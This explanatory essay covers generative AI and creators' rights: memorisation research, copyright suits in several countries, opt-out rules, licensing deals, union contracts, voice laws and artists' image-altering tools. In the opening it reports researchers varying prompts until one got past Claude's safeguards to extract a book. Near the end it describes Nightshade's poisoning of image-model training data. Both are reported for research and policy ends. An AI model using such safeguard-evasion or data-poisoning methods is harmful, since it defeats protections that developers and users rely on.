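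In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book, asked repeatedly for the continuation, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% without the researchers having to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers varied the prompt until one version got past its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% and then refused to continue.

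Harry Potter is an extreme case, because many copies and quotations of it are online. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the open models they tested had not memorized most books. Still, the Harry Potter result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn only general patterns. In the Anthropic case, Alsup was willing to assume that Claude had memorized the authors' books. He focused on Anthropic's filters, which kept the text from reaching users.

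Two European courts reached opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty later received permission to appeal parts of the ruling (Tobitt, 2025, *Publishers versus AI*).

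The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would output in response to simple requests. The regional court reasoned that the lyrics must therefore be fixed in the model's parameters. It counted this fixation as reproduction, even though nobody could locate a given line in them, and held OpenAI responsible for the outputs rather than the users who requested them.

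The courts differed partly because the Munich judges could see the model reproduce lyrics, while Stable Diffusion is far too small to hold most of the pictures it learned from. But the courts also seem to define a copy differently. Under the Munich approach, a work counts as copied if the right prompt makes the model reproduce it. This favours songwriters and poets, whose short, often-quoted works are easy to memorize, more than illustrators whose pictures only influenced the colours in a model's output.

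### Suits still in progress

The next major American ruling will probably come from New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a panel sent a dozen similar cases, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild, to Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. Stein could split the question, as the Wikimedia Foundation suggested in its brief. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT is likely to be fair use, but does not think the same of the chatbot fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

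The music cases may pose a stronger challenge to the idea that training serves a new purpose. According to Williams, the publishers suing Anthropic argue that lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics. If a judge agrees, Anthropic's position on lyrics will look more like Ross's. PYMNTS reports that the record company Warner Music settled with Suno and Udio, which make songs from text prompts. AI Law Wiki's *Cases* lists Universal and Sony as still suing Suno. It also covers Getty's American suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) gives the timetable for the case against Stability AI by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists.

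| Case | Claim | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | The company copied artists' pictures to train image generators | Judge let the main copyright claims proceed (August 2024) | Pending in August 2026; summary-judgment hearing set for 4 November 2026 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (US) | The company copied Getty's photographs for training | Judge refused most of the motion to dismiss (April 2026) | Proceeding after that ruling |
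| *New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft* | The companies copied articles to build competing products | Orders in 2026 narrowed some claims | Fair-use decision pending in November 2026 |
| Record companies v. Suno | Suno copied recordings for training | None on fair use | Warner settled; Universal and Sony still suing in August 2026 |
| Record companies v. Udio | Udio copied recordings for training | None on fair use | Two of three companies had settled by August 2026 |
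| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Anthropic copied song lyrics for training | None on fair use | Both sides sought summary judgment in 2026 |

### Losses that copyright does not reach

Some suits concern outputs rather than training. Disney, for example, is suing the image generator Midjourney over its pictures of Disney characters. Copyright protects a distinctive character as expression, so a studio can object even to a new picture of Darth Vader. An illustrator known for a style rather than a character has no comparable claim.

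Winning a case over training would help that illustrator only in part. It could bring damages for past copying and a stronger position in negotiating a licence. But a developer could still train on pictures licensed from other people, including lawful imitations of the illustrator's work, and sell a model whose output was close enough for the same clients. Market dilution is the only theory in these cases that would count income lost this way, and it applies only to unlicensed copying, so it would not help against a developer with permission for everything in its training data. If a games company uses such a model to make a misty landscape in Greg Rutkowski's manner, without reproducing any of his paintings, he loses the commission and has no copyright claim against anyone.

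## Can consent, payment and contracts protect creators?

Greg Rutkowski would be in a stronger position if he could refuse to let developers train on his paintings, or charge them for it. Lawmakers can grant either right without waiting for courts to decide whether training is fair use, and they have made very different choices.

### Permission to train

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. For works published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable so that web crawlers can detect it. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception with no opt-out.

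The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers dispute whether it covers generative models. In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian web publisher Like Company is suing Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its adviser Maciej Szpunar recommended on 3 November that the judges decline the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He treats training as copying, but his provisional view appears to be that the exception permits it and that this does not unreasonably harm rights holders. The judges don't have to follow him, but if they eventually adopt that view, Europeans who object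 to training will depend on the opt-out.

Opting out offers weak protection to anyone whose work circulates widely. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the crawlers it wants to keep out. Illustrators can put one on their own sites but not on Pinterest, where a fan may have posted the same drawing. A notice embedded in the image file may be lost when somebody takes a screenshot. Opting out also does nothing about copies that developers have already downloaded, and deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't change a finished model until the developer retrains it.

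The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the nonprofit that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website, whose terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated programs. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, partly because it found that such a notice was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy.

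Few people defend the present opt-out arrangements. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from the group behind the best-known open licences, says that there is no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry might help with reposted work if developers could match copies to registered originals, though cropping and editing would make matching unreliable. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026) presents the technology industry's case against forcing developers to adopt opt-out mechanisms that don't work, and prefers international standards.

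*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from negotiating over every item and still lets owners withhold their work, provided the notices follow a machine-readable standard. Biga also points out that copyright still applies to what a model generates, though that doesn't protect creators against imitation of their style.

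Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary requires companies to name their main datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content, with a lighter rule for small firms. A newspaper could learn from this that a developer had scraped its site, but an illustrator couldn't find out whether a particular drawing was in the training data.

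These rules may change again. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the European Commission invited views on copyright and AI from 29 September to 3 November. The Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has separate pages on licensing and on AI imitations of performers.

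Japan is more permissive and offers no general opt-out. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy a work for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy its expression. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised that the exception may not cover training meant to make a model output the expression of particular works. It is unclear how much this helps creators, because a developer can say it wants only the style. In October 2025 a trade group whose members include Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works without permission to train its video generator, Sora 2.

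Britain hasn't decided whether to change its copyright exception, which covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government said it preferred an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. Musicians and writers protested, and in March 2026 ministers told Parliament that they no longer had a preferred option. The stricter law remains, but a developer can avoid it by training abroad, as Getty found when it had to drop its training claim against Stability AI. The AI Act's preamble is meant to close that gap in the EU by applying the copyright-policy duty to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it.

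### Who gets paid

Some developers pay for training data even when they argue that the law doesn't require it. A licence reduces their legal risk and can give them material that isn't freely available online, such as newspaper archives and whole books. Most terms are private, but The Wall Street Journal reported the two newspaper sums below, authors who received the HarperCollins offer made it public, and Wiley, an academic publisher, disclosed its own total.

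| Deal | Disclosed or reported sum | Known share for individual creators |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | None public |
| New York Times and Amazon (2025) | $20–25 million a year | None public |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years | $2,500 to each author who agrees |
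| Wiley and several AI developers (2024) | $44 million expected in total | Royalties under existing contracts; authors could not opt out |
| Universal Music and Udio (2025) | Undisclosed | The companies said artists could choose to take part; rates not public |

HarperCollins asked its authors for permission first, so they could weigh a specific sum against the use they were allowing. Wiley's authors had no such choice because their contracts already gave the publisher the rights it needed. For most creators who have signed away rights, how much they benefit from a licensing market depends on an agreement they made long before AI was a consideration.

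Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from a European digital policy group, argues that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rights holders, leaving out individual creators and small developers. The table supports the first point, at least on who negotiates. Licensing all 482,460 books on the Anthropic settlement list at HarperCollins's price would cost a developer $2.4 billion for three years' use. One of the largest developers might be able to pay that, but a start-up couldn't.

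The charge is less persuasive for specialised models. Fairly Trained has certified several small music services, which need a suitable catalogue rather than a large part of the web. In a 2024 analysis that Liang and Lu cite, the economist Joshua Gans found that copyright protection improves welfare when a model is trained on an identifiable set of works whose owners the developer can contract with. For models trained on web-scale data, licensing in advance isn't feasible and the effect on welfare is ambiguous. Gans therefore suggests allowing the training and letting rights holders who are harmed claim compensation afterwards.

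Open Future proposes a shared fund instead of individual claims. Any company selling access to a model trained on public content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue into the fund, wherever it trained the model. Research and the free release of open-source models would be exempt. Collecting societies, which already distribute royalties for uses such as radio play, would pass most of the money to creators and rights holders, and the rest would go to institutions such as libraries and public broadcasters. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share, and nobody could waive the claim to payment, which should stop publishers from taking it in a standard contract.

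The proposal doesn't set the percentage or the shares. Suppose developers earned €10 billion a year from model access in the EU and paid 1%. If half of the resulting €100 million were split equally among a million authors and performers, each would receive €50. A levy on those terms would recognise that creators are owed something, but the payments would be too small to replace a lost commission.

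In exchange, creators would lose the opt-out for anything publicly available and could refuse only by putting work behind a paywall or another barrier. This would be a real loss for illustrators, who need public portfolios to attract clients. A counterargument is that the opt-out already fails for much of their work, and a small payment may be better than a right they can't enforce. Open Future consulted two developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which would both gain legal certainty from a levy. Mistral had already called for a European one. Brachmann (2026) reports in *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 27* that an Australian committee on AI has also recommended a payment mechanism.

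News publishers may soon be able to sell permission to use their articles in chatbot answers, separately from permission to train on them. Gemini, for example, can fetch articles while it is answering a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that under Szpunar's approach a chatbot provider can breach publishers' rights by scraping past a paywall or by giving answers that let readers skip the article. Anyone can still use the facts in the article.

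A publisher can make money from a right to refuse only if it can afford to refuse. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. Even if they can, the right belongs to the publishers, and the directive entitles journalists and photographers to an "appropriate share" of the revenue without setting an amount.

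### Union contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors secured more specific terms by striking in 2023, the writers for 148 days and the actors for 118. Under the Writers Guild of America's contract, AI output could not count as source material. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for an original one, so without this rule a studio could generate a poor draft and hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Studios also had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated, and they could not require writers to use AI. Illustrators hired to redraw AI-generated pictures have no comparable protection.

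The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Studios had to give the actor a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get the actor's consent. If a studio used a replica for extra scenes in a film the actor was already making, it had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. For wholly synthetic performers, the union won only notice and a chance to bargain. Video game performers won their own consent and disclosure rules in July 2025 after striking for almost a year. During a strike, they can also suspend consent to the use of their replicas.

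The writers' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so both unions had to negotiate again that year. The writers had reserved their right to object to training on their scripts but had not won payment for it. The actors faced a newer problem in Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose arrival, Liang and Lu note, intensified the argument over likeness. Before the talks, SAG-AFTRA had discussed making studios pay a fee, which people in the industry called the "Tilly tax", for using such characters.

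A union contract sets terms for the people studios hire, but it can't make studios hire anyone. It also doesn't bind outsiders who make videos with AI and compete for the same viewers. Unions can argue that their rules reduce the savings from AI, which removes one reason to cut jobs. This is plausible for writers, although film and television employment has fallen sharply while these terms have been in place.

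Most illustrators and novelists can't bargain collectively as screenwriters do. American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees, and studios usually employ screenwriters, even for short jobs. Freelance illustrators are independent businesses, so they could face a price-fixing claim for agreeing on a minimum rate or jointly refusing to work below it. The Authors Guild can publish model contract clauses, but it can't call a strike. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not take action against self-employed people who work alone and bargain collectively from a weak position, but they still need an organisation that clients will negotiate with.

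### Voices and faces

The law gives people more control over their voice and appearance than over their style. In September 2023 OpenAI asked Scarlett Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024 it demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that spoke in a voice called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant. She hired lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew the voice. The company said that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice and that it had never intended to imitate Johansson.

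The dispute never reached court. Johansson might have relied on a 1988 ruling for the singer Bette Midler, whose voice an advertising agency had imitated for a Ford commercial after she turned the job down. But that ruling concerned a deliberate imitation of a famous voice. The other actress also had an interest in selling her natural voice, even if it resembled a celebrity's.

Less famous performers have fewer options. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They say they later discovered that the company Lovo was selling AI versions of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York held that copyright did not protect their voices as such. He let them proceed under state laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's identity, so their protection depended partly on which state's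 law applied.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly covers simulated voices and allows claims against companies whose tools are mainly intended to make unauthorised replicas. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationally. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the May 2026 version as the bill's fourth introduction in roughly three years. Under the bill, people could sue distributors of unauthorised replicas, and platforms that failed to make a good-faith effort to remove them could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). S&P Global says the bill would override future state laws on replicas but keep existing ones.

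The main objection concerns free speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that platforms facing such penalties would remove lawful material to be safe. The sponsors point to exemptions for parody, news and documentaries, and to a procedure for restoring posts removed by mistake. These help, but a platform still risks far more by leaving a doubtful video up than by taking it down.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June. YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union supported it, but several senators said it needed more work. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it on his own (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

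The US Copyright Office had called for a federal law of this kind in its July 2024 report on digital replicas. The Office recommended that the law cover everyone, not only celebrities, and let people license their likeness but not sell it outright. It advised against extending the new right to artistic style, so a singer could stop a clone of her voice, but a painter would have no equivalent claim over an imitation of his style.

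### Work without a human author

American copyright law gives companies one reason to keep hiring people, because work made entirely by AI can't be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system listed as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must have a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The Copyright Office maintains that writing prompts does not by itself give a user enough control over the result to be its author, at least with present tools. The Office does register what a person adds. In 2023 it limited the registration of a comic book to the text and the arrangement, excluding the individual AI-generated images.

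A publisher that generates a whole novel therefore can't stop a rival from selling the same text, and a games company can't claim copyright in a character design that came straight from a model. The lack of copyright matters most for work that a company expects to exploit for years. A disposable social media advert doesn't need protection, and much of the work in the markets where substitution seems furthest advanced, such as stock images and marketing copy, is similarly disposable. A company can also have one person substantially revise AI output and claim copyright in the revisions, where it would once have employed several people to do the work.

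### Altering the image

Artists can also try to make their pictures less useful to a model. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free tool that slightly changes an image's pixels. People barely notice the changes, but they alter how a model processes the image's style. A model might process a charcoal portrait as if it were an abstract painting in thick, bright colours. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the altered portraits should get poor imitations of the artist.

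Nightshade, which the same team released in 2024, is designed to disrupt the model itself rather than to stop it imitating one artist. It alters a picture so that a model might treat a dog as a cat. If enough altered pictures enter the training data, the model starts to produce something else when asked for a dog. The team found that fewer than 100 such images could disrupt a single prompt in one version of Stable Diffusion. They wanted to make ignoring an opt-out expensive enough that developers would find it cheaper to license pictures.

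Researchers have since found ways to weaken both tools. Artists who rely on them may post more freely than is wise, because nobody can strengthen the protection on copies that others have already saved. The Chicago team never presented Glaze as a permanent solution, and a tool that makes imitation harder can still deter a casual imitator. But it can't change what models have already learned from unaltered pictures. Novelists can't use this approach, because readers would notice changed words.
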